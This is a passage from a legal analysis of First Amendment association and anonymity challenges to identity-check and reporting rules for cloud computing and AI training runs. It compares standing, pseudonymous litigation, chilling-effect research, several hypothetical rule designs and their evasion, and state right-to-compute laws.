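An advocacy group with its own cloud account could sue over the burden on its work. It would need a definite plan that it would give up because of the rule, such as renting a server next spring, rather than a vague wish to rent one someday.

The group could also assert its members' rights, as the Supreme Court let the NAACP do in 1958 because the members could not have done so themselves without revealing that they belonged. Individual members can probably sue as well. Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues (2026), in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport*, a law firm's guide to the decision, expect donors and members to be able to challenge demands for their identities. This would matter to the linguist in Ohio if the exile newspaper that held the account preferred to comply.

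However, a member may not find out about a demand in time. Technology companies "often (but not always)" notify users when officials ask for their information, according to the ACLU's *When the Government Demands Info About Your Online Accounts* (2026). Members can at least learn from a published rule that a log exists, even if nobody tells them when an official reads it.

#### The operator

An operator would have the least trouble establishing standing, because it would have to pay for the identity checks and could be fined for failing to perform them. But a party can normally assert only its own rights, and the operator's claim against having to record names and payment details is weak.

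Courts make exceptions for sellers. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the Supreme Court let a beer vendor argue that Oklahoma's drinking age discriminated against her young male customers. In *Virginia v. American Booksellers Association* (1988), it let booksellers raise the First Amendment rights of book buyers. A cloud operator could rely on both cases but would still have to show that some of its customers had an association worth protecting.

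Operators have occasionally sued on behalf of their users. Twitter did so in 2017 after customs officials demanded to know who ran @ALT_USCIS, an account critical of the Trump administration's immigration policies. The officials withdrew the demand within a day. My Privacy Blog's *The Unmasking Machine* contrasts Twitter's resistance with what it considers the industry's more recent surrender. A large operator may have little reason to fight a KYC rule, especially if its smaller competitors would find the checks harder to afford, and Microsoft itself has called for such rules.

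A small operator might be more willing to sue. It could also testify about lost customers, as Esperanza Gómez did when she challenged the reports on small cash transactions. Those losses would show that the operator itself was injured and would be some evidence that the rule deters people, although customers might leave because of the paperwork rather than fear for their privacy.

#### The trade association

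The Supreme Court held in *Hunt v. Washington State Apple Advertising Commission* (1977) that an association may sue for its members if at least one of them could sue alone, the case is related to the association's purpose, and the members do not need to take part individually. A cloud industry group could easily meet this test for complaints about compliance costs. The group would be less suited to represent a persecuted minority's language project, since its members are the companies that rent out the machines.

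A digital rights organization whose members rent servers would represent the people affected more directly. Courts disagree about whether such an organization must name an injured member in order to sue. In 2024 the Eleventh Circuit let a group sue on behalf of business owners the group identified only by letters of the alphabet.

A court generally needs only one plaintiff with standing for each remedy. An operator, whose costs are easy to prove, could therefore sue together with an advocacy group that has an association to protect.

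### Suing without revealing a name

Someone who sues to keep her name from the government would defeat her purpose by putting it on the complaint. Federal rules require a complaint to name the parties, but judges can let a plaintiff use a pseudonym after weighing her need for secrecy against the public's interest in open courts and the other side's ability to defend itself.

Her lawyer would normally file the complaint under the name "J. Doe" and ask the judge for permission to keep using it. The lawyer might give the judge her real name under seal. In many cases the defendant also learns the name and promises not to publish it, but that compromise does not work when she is hiding from the defendant, the government. Government lawyers could object that they cannot test the story of a person they cannot identify. The more she tells the court about her project as proof that the rule deters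 her, the easier she also is to identify.

Social media users have recently sued in this way. On October 16, 2025, a user suing as J. Doe asked a federal court to block two summonses that the Department of Homeland Security had served on Meta about the "Montco Community Watch" accounts. The department withdrew the summonses in January 2026, after both sides had argued the case, according to the *Stipulation of Dismissal* (2026). Doe stayed anonymous, but the case ended without a ruling that others could cite.

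In November 2026, four users filed a class action in Washington, D.C., over grand jury subpoenas to Bluesky, X and Meta. They allege that prosecutors are trying to identify anonymous critics of immigration enforcement. The case began under seal, and the plaintiffs still use pseudonyms in the public version. Their filings point to 35 subpoenas and suggest there are many more, according to the ACLU's *Lawsuit Alleges Sprawling Federal Grand Jury Investigation into Anonymous ICE Critics Online* (2026). The ACLU, which represents the plaintiffs, calls the case the first such challenge to proceed in public.

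These subpoenas would help a cloud customer show that her fear of officials is reasonable. But the users object to investigations of particular accounts as retaliation for political speech. She would be challenging an identity check that applies to every customer and involves no such retaliation.

### Evidence that people are deterred

A challenger must show some deterrence to have standing, but the Court has never said how much it must prove to win. *Chill* observes that neither the majority nor the dissent in *Bonta* offered a test. Research on other people can support a general challenge to a rule, but a group that wants an exemption needs evidence about itself, as the Socialist Workers Party had.

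#### Reading and searching after the Snowden disclosures

The best-known research examines the effect of the disclosures of June 2013, when newspapers published documents from Edward Snowden about the National Security Agency's surveillance of the internet. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, studied traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, over a 32-month period. He chose the subjects from a list of keywords that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media, and compared the articles' monthly views before and after the disclosures.

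Views fell by roughly 20 to 30 percent, depending on how Penney measured the change, and the long-term trend turned downward. Articles on less sensitive subjects did not show the same pattern. But Penney had only total page views, so he could not know who had stopped reading or why. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may also have raised interest in terrorism just before the disclosures, which would make the later fall look larger.

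Marthews and Tucker, in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, first released in 2014, used Google's published search volumes for 282 terms in 11 countries. They had people rate how likely each term was to get someone into trouble with the US government. In the United States, searches for the terms rated likely to cause trouble fell by about two percentage points after the disclosures, while searches for the other terms changed little. The effect was much smaller than the one Penney found, but the ratings make it harder to explain as a general decline in searching.

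Both studies support the idea that people avoid lawful activity when they think officials are watching. Neither tested what happens when a business asks for a customer's name. They also measured what people read or searched for on their own, and a person who skips a Wikipedia article gives up much less than one who leaves a group.

#### Donors who must give their names

Research on campaign contributions offers a closer comparison to a KYC rule because donors know they must give their names. *Political Participation and Civic Courage* (La Raja 2014) used an experiment within a national survey and found that some people would give less, or nothing, to avoid disclosing their identities. People surrounded by others with different political views were especially sensitive to disclosure. However, participants only said what they would do, with no real money at stake.

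Wood and Spencer's *In the Shadows of Sunlight* (2016) examined actual contributions in state elections and found almost no deterrence. When states made contributions more visible to the public, fewer than one donor per candidate was likely to stop giving. The paper found no larger effect among small donors or people with unusual political views, the donors courts tend to worry about most.

A government lawyer would rely heavily on that result because it weakens the assumption that every disclosure rule drives people away. But most candidates are less controversial than the NAACP was in Alabama, and the figures would not include donors who had already stayed away because of older disclosure rules. An average can also miss a small group with good reason to be afraid, such as exiles whose relatives still live under the government they criticize.

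#### What would count for cloud customers

A study of cloud customers would be more useful than any of these. Researchers could compare new accounts at operators that began checking identity documents with those at similar operators that did not. They would need to separate advocacy groups from ordinary businesses and fraudsters, because a fall in fraudulent accounts would mean the rule was working. Interviews with people who abandoned their applications could help distinguish fear of exposure from annoyance at the paperwork.

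Public comments are another possible source of evidence. The Commerce Department invited them in 2021, when it first sought advice on the identity check, and again after publishing its proposal in 2024. A comment that only objects to the loss of privacy adds little to a lawsuit. It would help more if a named group described a project it would abandon and explained whom it fears. Such a comment would be closer to the donors' declarations in *First Choice*, though the group would still have to repeat it under oath.

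The department is still taking comments on the November rule. Federal agencies generally accept anonymous comments, so a customer could describe how the rule had affected her without giving her name. But a judge would probably give an unsigned account little weight.

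## How different customer-identification rules would fare

If a cloud customer had standing to sue, sworn evidence that a KYC rule would deter her group, and a judge persuaded to apply exacting scrutiny, the outcome would depend mainly on the rule's design. A hypothetical group of volunteers illustrates this.

Forty Americans are training a model that explains deportation proceedings to immigrants in their own languages. They argue publicly that such help should be free. Fifteen use pseudonyms because they fear their employers or immigration officials. A charity in Oregon with five directors sponsors the project and holds the cloud account. It rents 1,000 H100 chips for 60 days, which costs about $2.9 million at $2 per chip-hour. Eleven volunteers log in to the machines, four of them under pseudonyms, including the coordinator, who decides what the group trains.

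| Rule | What the operator does | What the government learns about the volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Universal check | Verifies every customer, logs every connection and keeps the file | Nothing at first; on request, the charity's details and the IP addresses of eleven volunteers |
| Training report | Confidentially reports each customer whose training run exceeds 10²⁶ operations | Nothing, because their run is about a fiftieth of that size |
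| Subpoena-only file | Keeps the same file, but only on customers renting more than about 760 H100s | Nothing without a subpoena; with one, the same as under the universal check |
| Bulk list | Regularly sends the government the names of all customers above 760 H100s and their beneficial owners | The charity, its five directors and perhaps the coordinator's real name |

The 760-chip limit comes from the November 2026 export rule, but these invented rules would apply it to Americans too. The bulk list would include the coordinator's name if the rule counted people who control an account as well as those who control the customer.

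### What the government can prove about misuse

The government would defend any of these rules on national security grounds. Its best evidence is that Chinese companies that cannot buy the most advanced chips rent them instead. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how a company called Megaspeed filled new data centers in Southeast Asia with Nvidia chips worth billions of dollars and rented them out to large Chinese technology companies. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused the Chinese AI company Moonshot of training its models on Nvidia chips in Thailand to get around export controls.

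However, most such rentals were legal at the time (*中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, in the Chinese business magazine 财经). The Bureau of Industry and Security was still mapping the practice that August, according to Stanciuc's *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (2026). The bureau did not quantify the practice when it announced its rule in November (EconoTimes, *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad*, 2026).

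A challenger could also point to who wrote the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it. According to TechSpot, Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, took this as a sign that the Commerce Department had resisted. If the department that runs export controls had doubts, a judge might ask what they were. But courts usually defer to the executive branch as a whole on national security, so this would probably not decide a case.

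None of this evidence concerns Americans like the volunteers. To justify checking every account, the government would cite foreign hackers who rent American servers. Lu considers the evidence of malicious foreign use ample, but one of her sources is a 2024 OpenAI report about hackers who used OpenAI's own services, and a KYC rule for people who rent machines would not have identified them. The 2021 executive order on hacking supports the check better because it deals directly with rented servers.

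The case for requiring reports on training runs depends more on prediction. The government would argue that officials need to know about a dangerous model before anyone uses it, and a court would probably accept that as an important interest. The government would have a harder time showing that the information it demands would help.

### A check on every account

Hackers rent cheap servers as well as expensive ones, so the government has a reason to check small accounts. A verified name gives investigators a place to start. But a hacker can lie, use stolen documents, hide behind a shell company or buy access to somebody else's verified account. Lu lists these methods, citing comments that industry groups sent the Commerce Department in 2021.

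A judge would ask why operators must check every customer, since Roberts faulted California for collecting donors' names before it had any reason to suspect their charities. Operators could instead check customers after a warning sign, such as a mismatched payment card or a complaint about an attack. The 2024 proposal would let some operators replace identity checks with a good system for detecting abuse. A challenger could argue that this exemption shows the checks are not always necessary.

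The government has a good argument for checking customers' identities before an attack. A hacker may use a server for a few hours and abandon it, so a check that begins after the attack comes too late. The government could add that most accounts reveal no association, which makes it harder to justify striking down the rule for everyone.

A requirement that cloud providers keep connection logs for years is harder to defend than a requirement that they check customers' identities. The logs would cover people nobody suspects and would identify far more of a group's ordinary members than the name on the account does. A judge could strike down the logging requirement and leave the identity check in place.

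Leaks are a serious risk under this rule because hundreds of companies, some with poor security, would hold copies of customers' identity documents. But no single theft would expose everyone. The government would also point out that California had published its charities' files itself, while here an operator would be at fault. A customer could reply that the operator kept the file only because the rule required it.

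The check alone would do the volunteers little harm, since the charity can give its own name, but the log could expose the four who sign in under pseudonyms.

### Reports on the largest runs

A rule requiring a report on every run above 10²⁶ operations would be much easier to defend. Such a run costs about $140 million, so the rule would cover a small number of companies, most of which announce their models anyway. Few customers of that size could claim that a report revealed a private association.

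The size of a run is only a rough guide to danger. Lu notes that computing power does not reliably indicate a model's purpose or potential for misuse, and that some harmful models need very little of it. Still, exacting scrutiny requires a substantial relation between a rule and the government's interest, not a perfect one, and in *Buckley* the Supreme Court gave Congress broad discretion to choose reporting thresholds.

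The government could also require less information. An operator could report the size and dates of a run under an account number, and officials could request the customer's name if something worried them. A run of this size usually takes months, so they would often have time to ask. The government would reply that with so few reports, leaving out the names would protect almost nobody. A court would be unlikely to reject the rule just because this narrower option exists.

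A leak would mainly reveal trade secrets, such as the existence of an unannounced model. This would matter a great deal to the company, but the membership-list cases were about a different harm.

The volunteers would be unaffected only because the threshold is so high. Their run takes about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, so a threshold of 10²⁴ would put the charity's name in a government file. A judge who upheld the higher threshold might not uphold the lower one.

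### Files that only a subpoena opens

A rule that made providers keep customer records but hand them over only under subpoena would be close to what Roberts told California to do, which was to ask for names when it had a reason to want them. The rule would also exempt small customers. *Shultz* would help the government defend it against an early challenge.

Its weakness is that officials don't have to tell a cloud customer when they subpoena the customer's basic details, so the charity might never get the chance to object.

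A better version of this rule would require notice to the customer and time to go to court, unless a judge finds that notice would endanger an investigation. Congress gave some bank customers similar protection in 1978 but left out most organizations. A cloud rule would need to cover those organizations to help the charity.

The government would also have to justify how long operators keep the records. Federal law already lets investigators order a cloud company to preserve a customer's existing records for 90 days, renewable for another 90, while they seek legal authority to read them. This power weakens the case for keeping every connection log for years, although it does not help if the operator never collected a name or has already deleted it.

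This rule would have a good chance of surviving if it included notice and a short retention period. Without them, it would probably still survive a general challenge, but a group whose records officials had demanded could have a strong claim of its own.

### A list of every large customer

The bulk list most resembles California's rule. Officials would collect the names of people behind thousands of ordinary businesses to find a few who were hiding something. Ownership is relevant to the government's concern about Chinese companies, but the list would also include American hospitals, film studios and charities.

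Operators could check ownership themselves and report only customers with links to a listed country. The government could also use subpoenas. If it claimed neither would work, it would have to show it had seriously considered both. The Treasury's decision to stop collecting the names of most American companies' owners would make that harder to show.

The government's best argument is that only a central list can reveal a customer who divides a project among several operators, since no single operator would see all of it. This is a stronger reason than saving officials trouble, but it supports collecting only enough information to match accounts, which may not require every director's home address.

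A central file is also the most attractive target for thieves, and one leak could expose every large customer in the country. The volunteers would have more reason to be afraid, because immigration officials might get the list from another agency without asking the operator. The charity's directors would have to accept this risk or give up the project.

A court applying exacting scrutiny would probably strike down the bulk list, at least for American customers with no known foreign ties. A list limited to foreign-controlled companies would be much easier to defend, since many of those companies have no First Amendment rights.

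### Splitting runs, hiding owners and moving abroad

A developer could try to avoid a report on a run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations by dividing it equally between two operators, so that each sees only 7.5 × 10²⁵, which is below the threshold. Splitting would slow the run, because chips in distant buildings exchange data more slowly than chips in the same one. The November rule counts linked data centers together, but two unrelated operators may not know they are serving the same project.

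A developer could also rent through a shell company. According to 财经, using an offshore shell to hide who controls a customer, or giving a provider false documents, could already violate American law before the November rule. An identity check can help even when it fails to stop the rental, because prosecutors may later be able to prove that the customer lied.

Moving abroad may be easiest of all. Shortly before the November rule, Chinese AI companies were trying to reserve computing power outside China, according to Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026), which summarizes a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. Moonshot reportedly looked for capacity in Europe, mainly to run its models but also to train them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*.

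A rule that covers only American operators would not apply to these customers once they moved to foreign ones. The November rule reaches further because it applies to the export of American chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security also threatens import restrictions and tighter controls on chip sales against countries that tolerate evasion.

The government does not have to catch everyone. Suppose each identity check has a probability *p* of exposing a false identity, and an evader needs *n* accounts. If the checks are independent, the chance of exposing at least one account is:

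1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each check has a 10 percent chance of detecting a false identity, someone who opens ten accounts has about a 65 percent chance of being caught at least once. This assumes the checks are independent, which they would not be in practice, because a forged passport that fools one operator will often fool the next. But evasion still takes time and money, and each additional account gives investigators another opportunity to detect it.

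This reply helps the government show that a rule has a substantial relation to its purpose, but it helps less with narrow tailoring. If determined evaders can easily keep themselves out of the records, most of the people left in them are people the government had no need to identify. That is a problem for the universal check and the bulk list, but hardly for the training report, which covers almost nobody except those the government needs to identify.

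### Whether an exemption would be enough

The volunteers need the operator not to keep a record of who logs in. An exemption from the logging requirement would achieve this without a court having to abolish identity checks, so the government could still check ordinary customers.

To get an exemption from a court, the volunteers would have to show a reasonable probability of threats, harassment or reprisals. *Buckley* allows a new party with no history to rely on what has happened to similar groups, and the volunteers could make the same argument. They might cite the recent subpoenas aimed at anonymous critics of immigration enforcement. They would still need witnesses, and the best ones would be the people who most want to stay anonymous.

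A project that needs its chips next month also cannot wait for a final court decision. The Socialist Workers Party sued in Ohio in 1974 and did not win in the Supreme Court until 1982, although a temporary order protected it for much of that period.

The government could avoid much of this by writing an exemption into the rule. An established nonprofit would identify itself and one officer responsible for the account. The NAACP itself had been willing to name its officers. The operator would delete the volunteers' connection records after a short time. Criminals might set up fake charities to exploit the exemption, but investigators would still have the name of a responsible officer.

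Such an exemption would suit the universal check. For the subpoena-only file, a duty to notify the customer matters more than an exemption. An exemption would not fix the bulk list's main fault, collecting names without any reason for suspicion, because that affects every American customer on the list. Exempting only the volunteers would leave the fault in place for any group that could not afford a lawsuit.

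Even if a customer won, the ruling might not protect other customers. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges generally may not issue injunctions broader than necessary to protect the people who sued. It left open whether judges may set aside an agency's rule entirely, which is the remedy a challenger to the bulk list would want.

### What operators could refuse to do

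Operators would have their own objections, which Lu examines in most detail. Her article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* covers operators' claims of compelled speech and customers' claims of unreasonable searches, but does not analyze freedom of association.

#### Facts and judgments

Lu thinks operators would probably lose a challenge to a requirement that they report objective facts. She relies on *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements. Under the test that grew out of it, the government may require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information, as long as the requirement is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

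Customers' identity details and the date and size of a training run all fit this description. The government would also have to show that the requirement was reasonably related to a substantial interest, but Lu expects courts to be lenient about that when national security is involved.

*Zauderer* is an imperfect precedent because it concerned advertising, not confidential reports to an agency. Lu notes that several appeals courts have applied its test to rules with aims other than preventing consumer deception, but most of those cases concerned what businesses told the public. Her conclusion is still plausible because businesses routinely report facts to the government.

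A rule requiring the operator to judge a model's dangers is more questionable. The operator would have to decide what the model was for, which uses were malicious and whether the model could help with them. If the customer had encrypted its work, the operator would have to guess. Lu argues that these assessments may not be purely factual, so a court could apply stricter scrutiny.

Recent cases from California support her. In *AI and the First Amendment*, a discussion among appellate lawyers published by the investment firm a16z, Allon Kedem explains that some reporting laws for social media companies failed because merely defining harmful or hateful speech in the state's terms could change a company's message. "Malicious" is similarly loaded if it includes spreading misinformation, as it did in the 2024 proposal. A rule that asked only whether a run had exceeded 10²⁶ operations would avoid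 this problem.

#### Forced decryption

An operator that cannot read its customers' data might have to build a way to do so. Lu compares this to the FBI's 2016 demand that Apple write software to bypass the security of a shooter's iPhone. The FBI got into the phone by other means, so no court made a final ruling on whether the demand violated the First Amendment.

Some courts have treated encryption code as protected speech, particularly when academics used it to exchange ideas. Others distinguish code that expresses something from code that only makes a machine work. Lu argues that an operator's encryption does both, because it also embodies the operator's public promises about privacy. A rule forcing the operator to break it would then face strict scrutiny, and she expects a general backdoor to fail because it would expose many customers to find a few. Customers with bad intentions could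 also encrypt their data themselves.

This part of her argument is less certain. Many regulations force companies to redesign products they have advertised, and courts do not usually treat the new design as speech. The breadth of a backdoor is a stronger objection than the operator's inability to keep its promises.

#### Searching for the government

The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, not private companies acting on their own. An operator that searches a customer's files for its own reasons can generally report what it finds. But if the government makes it search, a court may treat the operator as a government agent, and the search may need a warrant.

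Lu draws on cases about images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires online services to report such images when they find them but does not require them to look. In a 2020 case, the Sixth Circuit therefore held that Google acted as a private party when it scanned a user's files. Lu thinks the 2024 training reports would survive a legal challenge for the same reason, because they depended on what an operator knew and did not require it to inspect every customer's work.

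Appeals courts disagree about whether officials need a warrant to open a file that software has flagged but no employee has looked at. Officials might therefore need a warrant to read the volunteers' training data if a program flagged it as suspicious. Courts also disagree about how much privacy customers give up by accepting an operator's terms of service.

Lu recommends limiting reports to facts that operators already have, though she acknowledges that the easiest information to collect may not be the most useful for finding dangerous models. A requirement to report names and IP addresses is the easiest to defend against an operator's speech claim, but those facts are also the most likely to expose a group such as the volunteers. A rule could follow all of Lu's recommendations and still need a separate defense against a freedom-of-association claim.

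### If exacting scrutiny does not apply

A judge might instead decide that renting chips is an ordinary purchase and apply rational-basis review. All four rules, including the bulk list, would then almost certainly survive. The government would not have to show that a narrower rule would not work.

Intermediate scrutiny could still apply if a customer showed that the rule burdened anonymous speech. The universal check would probably pass, as Texas's age checks did. The bulk list would be harder to defend, because the government would have to explain why collecting every large customer's name did not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

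Other laws would limit the government too. The Stored Communications Act restricts routine reports of customer records, regardless of what the First Amendment requires. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can set aside many agency rules if the agency ignored an important problem or failed to explain its choice. If the charity described the volunteers' situation in a public comment, the Commerce Department would probably have to respond. However, export controls are largely exempt from this kind of review.

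If an immigration agency used lawfully collected records to punish the volunteers for their opinions, the volunteers could bring a First Amendment retaliation claim. The claim would help them only after the harm had begun, and only if they could prove the officials' motive.

### State laws on a right to compute

Montana has created a separate protection by statute. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) covers government actions that restrict people's ability to own or use computing resources for lawful purposes and infringe their rights to property and free expression. Such restrictions must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. The act defines that interest as one the government cannot achieve by less restrictive means, so the test is stricter than exacting scrutiny.

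The act applies only to state and local government and does not override federal law, so it would give the volunteers no defense against a Commerce Department rule. It could matter if a Montana agency adopted its own identity check.

Even then, the volunteers would have to show that the check restricted their use of computing resources and infringed a fundamental right. The act's definition of government action includes conditions and permits, which helps them, but it refers to use by a resource's "owner or invitees", and a court would have to decide whether someone who rents a server is an invitee. The act does not mention anonymity or association.

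The Montana legislature could also pass a KYC law later and make an exception to its own act. It presented the act as an expression of rights in the state constitution, but judges would decide for themselves what the constitution protects. For now, the act limits agencies and cities more reliably than it limits the legislature.

A New Hampshire bill, the General Court's *Right to Compute Act* (2026), would have been more useful to the volunteers because it also relied on the state constitution's right to privacy. It did not become law, and legislators sent it for further study, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026). NetChoice, a technology trade group, had supported the bill in *New Hampshire HB 1124, The Right to Compute Act* (2026), arguing that the rights to speak and own property now depend on access to technology.

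State Policy Network's *Right to Compute Explained* describes a similar bill in Ohio. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, warned Ohio legislators that a loose definition of "compelling interest" could let regulators justify broad restrictions. A proposal in Idaho failed in committee, according to Gizmodo's *Right to Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US*. The article criticizes such laws for making AI harder to regulate while large companies are building new data centers.

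### Proving compliance without giving names

A regulator may not need a customer's name to get the information it wants. Chips could count the operations in a run and produce a signed total, which would show whether the run exceeded 10²⁶ operations. A trusted organization could check once whether a customer belongs to a Chinese company and issue a digital credential that discloses only that fact. Lu describes tools that would let regulators confirm compliance without seeing a customer's other data, including on-chip mechanisms that record how much computing power someone used and where.

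Cryptography could also address the best argument for the bulk list. Operators could convert customers' identities into coded values and compare them without revealing the names. They would identify a customer to the government only if that customer's combined accounts crossed the threshold. The government would learn less, but customers could not stay anonymous to the operators, which would have to verify identities well enough to recognize the same customer twice.

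The large cloud companies already sell confidential computing, which can include signed evidence of what software a machine is running. Mathematical proofs that a training run followed certain rules are much harder to produce for large models, because generating the proof can take far more computation than the run itself. As of December 2026, no one appears to have publicly shown a complete system that regulators could rely on for the largest commercial runs. Neither the 2024 proposal nor the November rule gives customers a general right to use such proof instead of identifying themselves.

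A court would be unlikely to strike down a rule just because the government had not used an unproven technology. But the government could not ignore simpler methods that already work, such as deleting records sooner or reporting a run under an account number. The charity could give the operator its own name and issue each volunteer a numbered login. If the operator kept no long-term log of IP addresses, its records would show that eleven people had used the machines, but not who they were.
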